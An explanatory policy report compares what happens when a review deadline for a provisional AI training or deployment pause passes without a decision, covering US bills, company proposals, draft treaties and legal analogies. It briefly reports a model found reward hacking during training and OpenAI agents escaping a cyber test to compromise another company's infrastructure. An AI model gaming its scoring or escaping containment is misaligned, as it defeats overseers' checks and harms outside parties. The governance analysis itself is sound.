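# Default Outcomes When an AI Pause Review Deadline Passes Without a Decision

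## What is a provisional AI pause, and what can follow a missed deadline?

A provisional AI pause is a temporary stop to an AI training run, or to the use of a trained model, that someone orders on preliminary evidence while a reviewing body decides whether the danger is real. During training, large numbers of specialized chips adjust the model's internal values, often for months, until it performs its tasks well. Partway through, engineers may test an unfinished copy and find a warning sign, such as the ability to break into computer systems without help. Stopping at once is cautious but expensive, and the test may have been misleading. A provisional pause lets someone stop the run now on weak evidence and leaves the reviewing body to judge the case later on better evidence.

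The later judgment usually has a deadline. If the reviewing body misses it, the outcome that takes effect is the default. The pause may end, continue until someone lifts it, or become a lasting halt.

### Who orders a pause, and what the review decides

A government agency, a court, an international body or the developer itself could order a pause, but few governments have given anyone a clear power to do so. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, conventions, technical standards and company policies, and found that only seven contained a binding requirement to stop something. The United States has no general federal power to order a pause. Its government used an export-control order to force the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

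Developers have sometimes stopped work on their own. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. Perez recounts that OpenAI paused the internal activities that fell short of stricter security controls and continued development in isolated test environments. In the same month Anthropic disclosed that in February it had rolled back part of a model's training after finding that the model was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its work was scored. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's written promise that "we will stop development" if a model reaches Meta's critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. In all of these cases the company judges its own evidence and decides when to resume, so no outside reviewer's deadline is involved.

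Regulators in other fields sometimes act before they know the cause of a problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence in March 2019, within days of the model's second crash. An AI regulator that paused a training run would be in a similar position.

The reviewing body must then determine whether the warning sign reflected a real ability or a flaw in the test. If the ability is real, the body must judge whether the danger justifies the downsides of stopping, and whether a lesser measure, such as tighter security, would be enough. It can lift the pause or uphold it. An upheld pause becomes a confirmed halt, meaning a stop with no near end date.

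Which activity the pause covers also matters. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates the power to restrict training from the power to restrict post-training (further training that adapts a model after the main run) and inference (running a finished model). A ban on training would not address a dangerous model that already exists, so the authorities would have to restrict its use.

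### Why legislatures set deadlines

Congress delegates a question to an agency because the agency knows more about it, so Congress can rarely write the answer into the statute. Gersen and O'Connell argued in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) that a legislature that cannot control the content of a decision can still control the agency's procedure or timing. Similarly, a judge who finds that an agency has delayed too long can seldom dictate the result, so the judge orders the agency to act by a certain date.

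A deadline suits an AI pause well because legislators can write a time limit such as 60 days into a bill even though they can't specify in advance which test result proves that a half-trained model is dangerous. The deadline gives some protection to the developer, whose chips are idle because of evidence that nobody has yet examined properly. It also pushes the reviewing body to put the case ahead of its other work.

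Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines speed agencies up only modestly. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) puts the average time saved at a few months, for regulations that typically take one to two years. Gersen and O'Connell also warned that deadlines draw resources away from other work and can lower the quality of decisions.

A deadline sets when a decision is due, but not what happens if none is made. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, explains that when an agency misses such a deadline, injured parties have grounds to sue, but the agency can still act after it. The outcome of these suits is uncertain. Sylvester (2024), in *Compelling Compliance*, describes a split between two federal appeals courts over whether to order a late agency to act, though neither will tell the agency what to decide. The Tenth Circuit issues the order, while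 the D.C. Circuit weighs the missed deadline alongside other factors, such as the agency's competing priorities.

If a law on AI pauses set a deadline but no default outcome, the developer could go to court to obtain a decision. Meanwhile, whether the run stayed paused would probably depend on the wording of the original order. Whoever drafted it would have chosen the default, perhaps without noticing, because an order with an end date would expire, while an order "until further notice" would stay in force.

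Congress sometimes chooses the default outcome for a missed deadline, in what lawyers call a hammer provision. For example, a 1984 waste law banned certain disposal methods if regulators failed to issue rules for them in time.

### Three defaults on day 61

For a provisional pause there are three basic defaults:

- Under a **lapse rule**, the pause ends unless the reviewing body confirms it in time.
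- Under a **persistence rule**, the pause continues until the reviewing body lifts it.
- Under an **escalation rule**, silence turns the provisional pause into a confirmed halt.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty with a rule much like the lapse rule. The treaty's technical director could immediately change the limits on training where inaction would pose a security risk, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

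In a hypothetical case, a developer is three months into training a large model. On day 0, a routine test suggests that the unfinished model can find and exploit software flaws without human help. A regulator orders the run to stop and sends the case to a nine-member panel, which has until day 60 to decide. Confirming or lifting the pause requires five votes. On day 60, four members vote to confirm it, four vote to lift it, and one abstains because she finds the test results inconclusive.

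| Default | The run on day 61 | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse rule | The developer may restart training from its last saved copy | A new order from the regulator |
| Persistence rule | Training stays off, and the pause remains provisional | Five votes to lift, on day 61 or any later day |
| Escalation rule | Training stays off, and the pause is now a confirmed halt | A successful appeal, or a fresh application by the developer |

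The votes are the same in every row. The chips stay idle under both the persistence and escalation rules, but the legal position differs. Under the persistence rule, the panel still owes a decision, and the abstaining member could settle the case the following week. The escalation rule ends the review even though five members never agreed that the danger was real. Under the lapse rule, training resumes without five members having agreed that it was safe. Each rule would produce the same result if the panel had been short of staff and had never voted.

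In administrative law, an agency's silence after a deadline can count as a decision. Under deemed approval, it counts as granting the application. Under deemed refusal, it counts as a denial, usually so that the applicant can appeal. The effect on a pause depends on who applied for what. If the developer applied to restart the run, deemed approval ends the pause, while deemed refusal keeps it in place but lets the developer appeal. If the regulator applied to have the pause confirmed, deemed approval confirms it, and deemed refusal allows the developer to resume.

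The default is also tied to the burden of proof, which covers two duties. The first is to produce evidence. In the example, the regulator might have to submit the logs of the day-0 test, and the developer would then have to respond with its own tests. The second is to persuade, and the side with this duty loses if the question stays unresolved. A four-to-four vote leaves the question unresolved, so the regulator loses under the lapse rule and the developer loses under the other two rules.

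### A wait before starting and a stop in midcourse

A provisional pause and a waiting period both involve a reviewer and a time limit, but a provisional pause interrupts something already under way, while a waiting period delays something that has not begun. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation proposes a waiting period. Its clause on missed deadlines, quoted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), would let a developer release a new model if the government's evaluators did not finish in time.

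A waiting period normally applies to every model above some threshold, whether or not the model seems suspicious, so it may expire without a decision because nobody has found a problem. A pause, however, begins with a specific warning, which is still unanswered if the deadline passes without a decision. A default that is sensible for routine clearance may therefore be a poor one for a pause, and laws on waiting periods are weaker precedents than they first appear.

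Interruption can also cause harm. S.B. 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Stopping a training run doesn't interrupt service to customers, because none depend on an unfinished model, but the developer still pays for idle hardware and may lose ground to its rivals.

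Most current AI proposals concern the release of a model. OpenAI's blueprint would require an evaluation before public release, and Khan notes that Anthropic's rival plan would let the government block or reverse deployments. The binding laws in Perez's survey mostly target a service, its use or its availability on the market, and only three apply to a system in operation. Fewer proposals cover training. S.B. 1047 did, since its "full shutdown" included the training run. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (total arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.

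There is good reason for a pause to cover the period before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped onto the open internet during an internal test of cyber capabilities, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. A rule that applied only at release would not have stopped that test.

### How often agencies miss deadlines

The choice of default matters because reviewing bodies can miss their deadlines. Sylvester reports that US agencies missed over 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, more than half of those Congress set.

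The number comes from *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley 2015), a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank. Atherley collected more than 4,320 deadlines from the government's published agenda of planned regulations and had usable compliance data for 2,684. Agencies met 47.4 percent of these and missed about 1,412. (The study's conclusion gives "nearly 1,300", which does not match its data.) "More than half" is therefore a share of the deadlines with usable data, and the share for all deadlines is unknown.

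Wu also cites Gersen and O'Connell's finding that agencies finished about 386 days late on average, and a government audit that found the Environmental Protection Agency had missed the deadline for 256 of 338 actions under the Clean Air Act.

All of this evidence concerns the writing of regulations, which involves drafts and public comment. Reviewing a single training run is a narrower job and might go faster, so the panel in the example would not necessarily miss half its deadlines. Atherley found that agencies met more than 70 percent of their deadlines in 2000 but fewer than 35 percent in 2011, when a large amount of work under new health-care and banking laws fell due. A small AI panel could also miss deadlines if several developers reported warning signs in the same month.

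Agencies did better with deadlines set by courts, meeting nearly 80 percent of them. That may show that enforcement works, but the comparison is rough because two agencies accounted for most of these deadlines.

Legislators are partly to blame for missed deadlines because they pick dates that no agency could meet. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress demanded more than 400 financial rules within one year, and according to Wu, agencies had written only 224 by May 2023. If a legislature chose 60 days for an AI review because it sounded prompt, many cases would end in the default outcome.

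## What do AI proposals and bills say about a missed deadline?

Most of the AI proposals with a rule for a missed deadline let the developer go ahead. The most detailed rule is in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. Its emergency order against a model would lapse after 45 days unless the Secretary of Commerce replaced it with a final one. Anthropic has suggested a similar rule with a court as the reviewing body, and OpenAI would let developers release a model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. By contrast, under the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a halted training run would stay halted until officials allowed it to resume. None of these four would treat silence as confirming a halt, as Article 79 of the EU AI Act can.

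### The FRONTIER Act's 45-day order

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traced it to a broader draft called the Great American AI Act.

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's treaty. The risk must be that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a kind the Act lists, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

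The Secretary would act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and it can come before anyone has prepared a technical assessment. A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. If the developer waited as long as possible before asking for a hearing, a provisional order would run like this:

- Day 0: the Secretary serves the order on the developer, and it takes effect.
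- Day 10: the developer's time to request an expedited hearing runs out.
- Day 40: the Secretary's 30 days to hold the hearing and rule run out.
- Day 45: the order lapses unless a final order has replaced it.

A developer can shorten the order by requesting a hearing early, because the order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the Secretary's ruling, whichever comes first. If the developer asked for a hearing on day 0, the Secretary would have to rule by day 30, and the developer could restart by day 37 if no final order followed. The sponsors' outline, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), gives only the 45-day figure.

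The bill requires the Secretary to rule on the hearing request by day 40 but sets no penalty for failing to do so. The Secretary cannot issue a final order while a request is unanswered, and can issue one only while the provisional order is in force. If the Secretary never ruled, the provisional order would therefore lapse on day 45 and the developer could resume training. A late ruling, on day 43 for example, would leave the Secretary two days to issue the final order.

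After a provisional order lapses, the Secretary could issue a second one against the same or similar work only if the facts were "materially different" from those behind the first. This prevents a regulator from keeping a model idle with a chain of 45-day orders. It would also stop the government from issuing another order on the same facts if the danger was real and the office had merely run out of time. In the earlier example of the paused training run, the day-0 test could support only one provisional order, so the regulator would need something new to stop the run again, such as a second test with a worse result.

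Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control order like the one that led to the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models would be unenforceable if it were based on that risk.

The final order is the bill's closest equivalent to a confirmed halt, but it too lapses, after 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding on the current facts for each renewal. A single finding could therefore support a stop of at most 135 days (45 provisional and 90 final).

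One deadline in Section 8 works differently. A developer under either kind of order may ask the Secretary to rescind it, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The bill has no specific rule for a late answer, but under its general rule an order stays in force until it lapses or the Secretary rescinds it, unless a court or a hearing sets it aside. If the Secretary doesn't answer in time, the model therefore stays stopped, but only until the order lapses after 45 or 90 days at the latest.

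The lapse rule matters all the more to developers because, apart from constitutional challenges, no court could review a provisional order until a final order had followed it. If the provisional order lapsed, the developer would have lost up to 45 days of training without a judge examining the evidence. Its protection in that period would come from the hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order, and from the expiry date.

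Under the bill, the Secretary would have seven days to tell four congressional committees that an order had lapsed and why, even if the cause was neglect. Part of the explanation could be classified. The bill requires publication of final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not of provisional orders, so the public might not learn of a lapse.

It is less clear whether Section 8 applies to a half-trained model. The section covers "development", and the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun to train a frontier model. However, a frontier model must have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and someone must have made it available or used it in commerce. A developer three months into a training run could argue that its unfinished model meets neither condition. This reading is probably unintended, since a power over development would mean little if it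 began only after development had ended.

*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, welcomes the hearing, the government's burden of proof and the duty to rescind an order once the risk has passed, but criticizes how cases would reach the Secretary. Only the licensed auditors of the largest developers, roughly five companies, would be required to refer cases, and they would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would not have to act on the report. The bill also appropriates no money for the new office that would run the system. The commentary does not link the missing budget to the 45-day limit, but an office with few staff would be more likely to miss that deadline, which under this bill would lift the restrictions on the model.

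### A court as the reviewing body

Anthropic had suggested a lapse rule a month earlier. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) lists several ways to keep a regulator from overusing a power to block dangerous models. One is to make the agency sue for every remedy. The law could then allow provisional remedies for imminent catastrophic risks, "reversed after a set period if a court does not uphold them". The framework does not specify the period's length. It presents the idea as one option that legislators could combine with others, and mentions fast-tracked lawsuits as an alternative.

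Anthropic's option differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who reviews the case. Under the bill, the Secretary issues the provisional order, holds the hearing or appoints the officer who holds it, and decides whether to make the order final. Anthropic's option leaves the decision to a judge, which gives the developer a more independent reviewer, but the agency could lose a well-founded restriction because of a delay it could not prevent. Fast-tracking would reduce that risk, and the two ideas would work better together than as alternatives.

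Anthropic's remedies are also narrower. They are fines, bans on releasing further models, and, in extreme cases, limits on the use of models already released. None would stop a training run. The ban on further releases has no time limit and would last until the developer corrected its violations.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to a different department. The Department of Homeland Security could order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, the FRONTIER Act's claim to be the only route could cancel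 much of this power, unless the AI Kill Switch Act expressly referred to Section 8.

### Reviews before release

OpenAI's blueprint would create a waiting period before the most capable AI models are released. During that period, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, would have to evaluate them. Congress would set the time limit. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the blueprint would permit developers to deploy "without penalty".

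OpenAI's argument rests partly on iterative deployment, which means releasing models in successive versions and learning from how people use them. A review with no firm end would discourage this. The company also prefers several sources of expertise to a single gatekeeper, and would let developers share a model with outside testers before or during CAISI's review. If CAISI then missed its deadline, others might still have examined the model.

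The default is consistent with the rest of the plan, because CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release. A developer that disagreed could go ahead as long as it published CAISI's findings and its own response. A missed deadline would deprive the public of those findings and the time to act on them.

In a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan objects that "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest". CAISI would be most likely to miss its deadline when several companies had new models ready at once, and the requirement would then lapse. Khan calls this "automatic permission" and argues that it reverses the usual logic of precaution. Published findings and later lawsuits may be enough for most risks, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests either funding CAISI to keep pace with the number of models or changing the default, for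 example to a time-limited extension. Khan also grants that it is valuable to keep a single government censor from standing between a company and its release.

OpenAI's plan has two features that soften the objection. Federal agencies would have to refuse frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, so a model released by default could still be shut out of government computers, but this protects only the government. The compulsory evaluations would also begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, though its capacity would then have to keep up with the industry. Khan notes that the draft of the Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects it to be shorter of expert staff than of computing power.

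A time-limited extension is a sensible answer to a temporary backlog, but a default is still needed because CAISI could miss the second date too. The agencies that Gersen and O'Connell studied were more than a year late on average when writing regulations. If reviews of AI models ran even a fraction as late, a few extra weeks would often only postpone the same choice.

The current federal system is voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, developers can give the government access to a new model during a 30-day window before release. Participating developers need no permission to release the model when the 30 days end, even if the testers have not finished. Two months later, five senators complained about how the administration was running the system. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes the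 oversight of new models as unpredictable and the standards for judging their risks as opaque.

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced in July, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights (the internal values that training sets), at least 21 days before release. The bill sets no deadline for the NSA to finish its tests and doesn't say what happens if they are unfinished on day 21. The NSA would only issue guidance to inform voluntary action by the developer, so if it issued none, the developer could release the model just as it could after a clean result. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

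Under the penalty clause, a developer that failed to give access on time would owe at least $100,000 for each day that the model was available without the NSA's guidance. A developer that had met the 21-day rule would not be fined, but for one that had broken it, each day the NSA took to issue its guidance would add to the fine. The developer could avoid this by withdrawing the model and giving access within seven days of a warning from the Attorney General.

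### Treaties that limit training

International proposals deal with longer stops, and they differ on what should happen when nobody decides. Under Article IV of MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, a halted training run could resume only with approval from the treaty's technical body. This is a persistence rule, since the run would stay stopped until the body approved it. The treaty would also require approval before any training between its two thresholds, so a new run in that range could not start without a decision.

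The treaty therefore has two opposite defaults. The technical director's emergency changes to the limits lapse unless the Executive Council approves them, while a halt to a particular run continues until officials lift it, even if the run was stopped by mistake. The defaults may differ because the first is meant to restrain one official's power to rewrite the treaty and the second is meant to restrain developers.

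Scher and colleagues' reasoning about the thresholds supports this default, though they do not argue for it in those terms. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they regard a limit that is too high as far worse than one that is too low, so they recommend caution. They expect the halt to last until developers can safely build superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task), which could take decades. They accept that this would impose costs on industry and mean giving up some useful AI and the US lead in the field. A reader who puts the risk of extinction far below their figure of around 10 percent would have much less reason to accept a halt with no end date.

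Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar limit on training and asks when states should relax it. He scores each possible condition on four qualities. The most important is accuracy, meaning how well the condition tracks whether the risks have been dealt with. The others are respect for national sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent in earlier treaties. A fixed time limit scores high on verification and precedent, because the date is easy to check and many treaties have used time limits, but it scores low on accuracy.

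He has two objections to fixed limits. Developers who are confident the parties won't renew the agreement can use its last months to prepare to expand, so the restrictions would have to cover preparation as well and would be harder to enforce. A known end date also gives everyone with a stake in the outcome an obvious time to lobby governments. Both objections apply less strongly to a 45-day order. A developer can keep its engineers and chips ready for day 46, but it has little time to build anything new.

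Even so, Finke recommends a fixed limit as a stopgap while experts work out something better. The treaty would end after five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could agree to extend the treaty by two years or to terminate it. A state could also withdraw early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

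Finke does not say what would happen if the parties agreed on neither an extension nor termination. The more likely reading is that the treaty would expire, because it "should end after 5 years" and an extension needs consent. But he also describes termination as something the parties may agree to, which could mean the treaty stays in force if they disagree. One sentence in the treaty could settle this, but states on opposite sides would probably fight over it, because the default would determine which side had to persuade the other.

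One example is New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments completed a five-year extension in February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire. Finke recounts that Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. He found that none of the treaties he surveyed listed specific conditions under which the whole agreement would end.

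Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a computing threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Their summary of the treaty contains no deadline for reviewing such a pause.

### Bills without a settled default

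Three other efforts in Congress could lead to a power to stop AI models. A separate Warner bill would create an AI Safety Board. Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that a Republican senator had blocked Warner's AI safety bill by objecting to it and that Warner would keep trying to pass it.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. People who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* said it was the only AI safety bill with a viable chance of passing before 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators were still negotiating in mid-September, so what would happen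 after a missed deadline was undecided. If the final bill let the government block a model on early evidence, it would need to say what happens when nobody confirms or lifts the block in time.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would impose a permanent ban and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would have no provisional stage or expiry date, so it would not lapse if a regulator were slow to act. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI development. By then, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

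Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will die. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and they could change the default.

| Text | What it stops | Deadline | Default if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Development, release or internal use of a model | 45 days, or sooner after a hearing | The order lapses |
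| FRONTIER Act, final order | The same activities | 90 days, renewable | The order lapses |
| FRONTIER Act, request to rescind | The same activities | 14 days | The order stays in force until it expires |
| Anthropic's framework | Release or use of a model | A set period of unstated length | The restriction ends unless a court upholds it |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release of a new model | For Congress to set | The developer may release the model |
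| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, because access is voluntary | 30 days | The developer may release the model |
| Warner's July bill | Release, for 21 days after the NSA gets access | None for the NSA's tests | The developer may release the model |
| Scher and colleagues, halted run | A training run | None; the run needs approval to resume | The run stays stopped |
| Scher and colleagues, emergency change to limits | Training above the new limit | 30 days | The change expires |
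| Finke's agreement | Training above a computing limit | 5 years, plus 2 if the parties agree | Unstated, but probably expiry |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Unsafe models | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence | None, because the ban is permanent | The ban continues |

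## What happens when a restriction lapses unless it is confirmed?

Under the FRONTIER Act's 45-day order and Anthropic's court-confirmed remedies, a restriction ends unless someone confirms it in time. Much older American rules on restraining orders and endangered species work the same way. The case for such a rule is that whoever imposes a restriction should have to justify it, that an agency should not be able to prolong one by neglect, and that a short, fixed time limit makes early action on weak evidence easier to accept. The main objection is that a dangerous training run may restart only because the reviewers were slow.

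### The arguments for an expiry date

A regulator that pauses a training run stops a lawful activity on preliminary evidence. If the regulator still cannot persuade the reviewing body after 60 days, the developer has a fair claim to resume the run.

This argument is fairly strong when a panel has studied the evidence and remains unconvinced, as in the earlier example, where the panel split four to four with one abstention. A lapse rule also ends the restriction when the panel never reached the case, but the argument is much weaker then, because the missed deadline shows only that the panel was busy.

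An agency may neglect a review because it loses little while a developer's chips sit idle. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, similarly complains that deadlines for state permits "lack teeth". It proposes treating a permit as approved and refunding the fee if the agency takes more than 30 days on a simple case or 60 to 90 days on a complex one. It says Georgia, Virginia and South Carolina have done this.

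A lapse rule does put pressure on the agency to decide on time, but if the agency were late anyway, much of the harm would fall on the people exposed to a dangerous model. The Mackinac Center considers a related problem, that the federal government might take away Michigan's power to issue permits if applicants began receiving them by default. It replies that this would happen only if missed deadlines became widespread, which it considers unlikely. Atherley's count of missed federal deadlines gives some reason to doubt that prediction.

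An expiry date can also let a regulator issue the first order, on day 0, sooner. A regulator may hesitate to stop an expensive run because of one odd test result if the stop could last for years. If the pause ends by day 60 unless someone confirms it, a mistake delays the developer by two months at most. But an order based on weak evidence leaves the reviewers with more to find out before the deadline. A small panel is therefore most likely to leave a review unfinished in the cases where an expiry date makes it easiest for the regulator to act.

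### Restraining orders

A temporary restraining order is the closest courtroom parallel to a provisional pause. It lets a judge block someone's actions before that person has had a chance to respond. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026), allows this only if sworn facts clearly show that the applicant would otherwise suffer immediate and irreparable harm.

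An order issued without notice to the other side expires after 14 days at most. The judge can extend it for a similar period for good cause, and the restrained party can agree to a longer extension. To keep the restriction after that, the applicant needs a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant only after the other side has had notice.

Rule 65 also makes the order less likely to expire before anyone has considered the case. The court must hold the injunction hearing as early as possible, ahead of everything except older matters of the same kind. If the applicant doesn't pursue the case at the hearing, the judge must dissolve the order. The restrained party can ask the judge to dissolve it sooner, on two days' notice. A law on AI pauses could copy all of these rules, for example by requiring the panel to hear a paused case before its other work.

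An applicant for a restraining order must normally put up money to compensate the other side if the order proves wrongful, but the US government is exempt. Under the same exemption, a developer whose run was wrongly stopped by a regulator would have no such fund to claim against, so the expiry date would be its main protection against a long and mistaken pause.

The 14-day limit can end an order that the judge might have been willing to extend. Virginia Rocket Docket Blog's *EDVA Judge Holds That a Temporary Restraining Order Ends at the Close* (2023) describes a case against online sellers accused of counterfeiting. On 8 June 2023 a federal judge in Virginia froze the sellers' PayPal and Alipay accounts, and on 22 June she extended the order to 6 July. On 6 July the company suing them asked for a second extension, apparently after the court had closed. The judge wrote the next day that she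 had not had enough time to consider the request, and on 25 July she refused it because the order had already expired.

She never found that the company had stopped needing the order. According to the blog, Rule 65 may require only that the applicant show good cause before the order expires, not that the judge rule by then. The company did not make that argument. A law on AI pauses should state explicitly which of these it requires. If a request made in time keeps the pause in force until the panel answers, a regulator that files on day 59 won't lose the pause because the panel is slow. The developer would then need a limit on how long the panel could take.

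North Dakota's own Rule 65, published by the North Dakota Courts, allows more time for slow courts. A restraining order lasts 28 days, but if the applicant cannot get a hearing between days 21 and 28, the judge can extend it until the earliest possible hearing date. After the hearing, the judge can extend it by up to 14 days to reach a decision, or longer for good cause. Under a similar rule, the AI panel in the example could keep the run paused for two more weeks while the abstaining member studied the test results. But a panel that was always short of staff could keep finding that no earlier hearing was possible, leaving the pause with no real end date.

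### Emergency listings of endangered species

Emergency listings under the Endangered Species Act last much longer than restraining orders, and they deal with irreversible harm. When an emergency puts a species at significant risk, the government can list it at once, without the usual public consultation. The listing makes it illegal to harm the animals, which can stop building work on their habitat. The current regulation, *§ 424.20 Emergency rules* (eCFR), requires the government to publish detailed reasons. The listing ends after 240 days unless officials complete the normal procedure first.

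In an early example, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1982) announced in a May press release that an emergency listing would stop a private land development from harming two kinds of small fish found only at Ash Meadows, a desert wetland northwest of Las Vegas. Meanwhile, officials would work with the developer on changes to the project. Sixty days of an AI pause could serve a similar purpose if the AI developer used them to tighten its security or retest the model.

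A court has accepted that an expiry date can justify acting on weaker evidence. In August 1989 the Secretary of the Interior listed desert tortoises in the Mojave Desert on an emergency basis, partly because a fatal, apparently contagious disease was spreading among them. The city of Las Vegas, the state of Nevada and several property developers sued, arguing that the evidence of disease in Nevada was poor. The trial judge agreed that the evidence was inconclusive but refused to block the listing.

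The D.C. Circuit upheld that refusal. Silberman (1989), in *City of Las Vegas v. Lujan*, reasoned that Congress must have expected a less thorough investigation for emergency listings, because it required the normal procedure afterwards. The Act also requires the Secretary to withdraw an emergency listing if substantial evidence is lacking, which implies that the Secretary can issue one with less. At that stage the Secretary had to rely on the best available data, even if they were "quite inconclusive".

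The decision supports the argument about early action well, but the tortoise's history may limit how far it applies to AI. The government had concluded in 1985 that the tortoise deserved protection but had put more urgent species first. In 1988 Congress had told the Secretary to use the emergency power promptly for species in that position. Silberman read this as an instruction to "shoot first and ask [all of the] questions later" for those species. An unfinished AI model with one bad test result would have no such history, so a court might ask for more evidence.

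Officials have often struggled to finish the normal procedure within 240 days. The worst delay among the cases below affected the Columbia Basin pygmy rabbit, a population in Washington State with fewer than 30 animals left in the wild. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2003), the Service issued an emergency listing for the rabbit on 30 November 2001 and proposed a permanent listing the same day. It extended the public comment period in February, at the request of state agencies and private interests, and again on 17 July, this time to 1 August, three days after the emergency listing was due to expire.

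The emergency listing expired on 29 July 2002, and no permanent one replaced it until 5 March 2003. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service brought the new rule into force immediately because the threats to the rabbit "remain imminent and severe". The lapse in federal protection did not reflect a judgment that the danger had passed. State law still made it illegal to kill the rabbits during those seven months but did not protect their habitat.

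| Species | Emergency action | Expiry | Permanent rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Basin pygmy rabbit | 30 November 2001 | 29 July 2002 | 5 March 2003 | 219 days |
| Sierra Nevada bighorn sheep | 20 April 1999 | 16 December 1999 | 3 January 2000 | 18 days |
| Sacramento River winter-run chinook salmon | 4 August 1989, renewed 2 April 1990 | None before the permanent rule | 5 November 1990 | None |
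| Snake River chinook salmon | 18 August 1994 | April 1995 | None; proposal withdrawn in January 1998 | Does not apply |

The dates for the sheep come from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Sierra Nevada Bighorn Sheep* (2008). Four cases cannot show how often protection lapses, but they show different ways a lapse can happen or be avoided.

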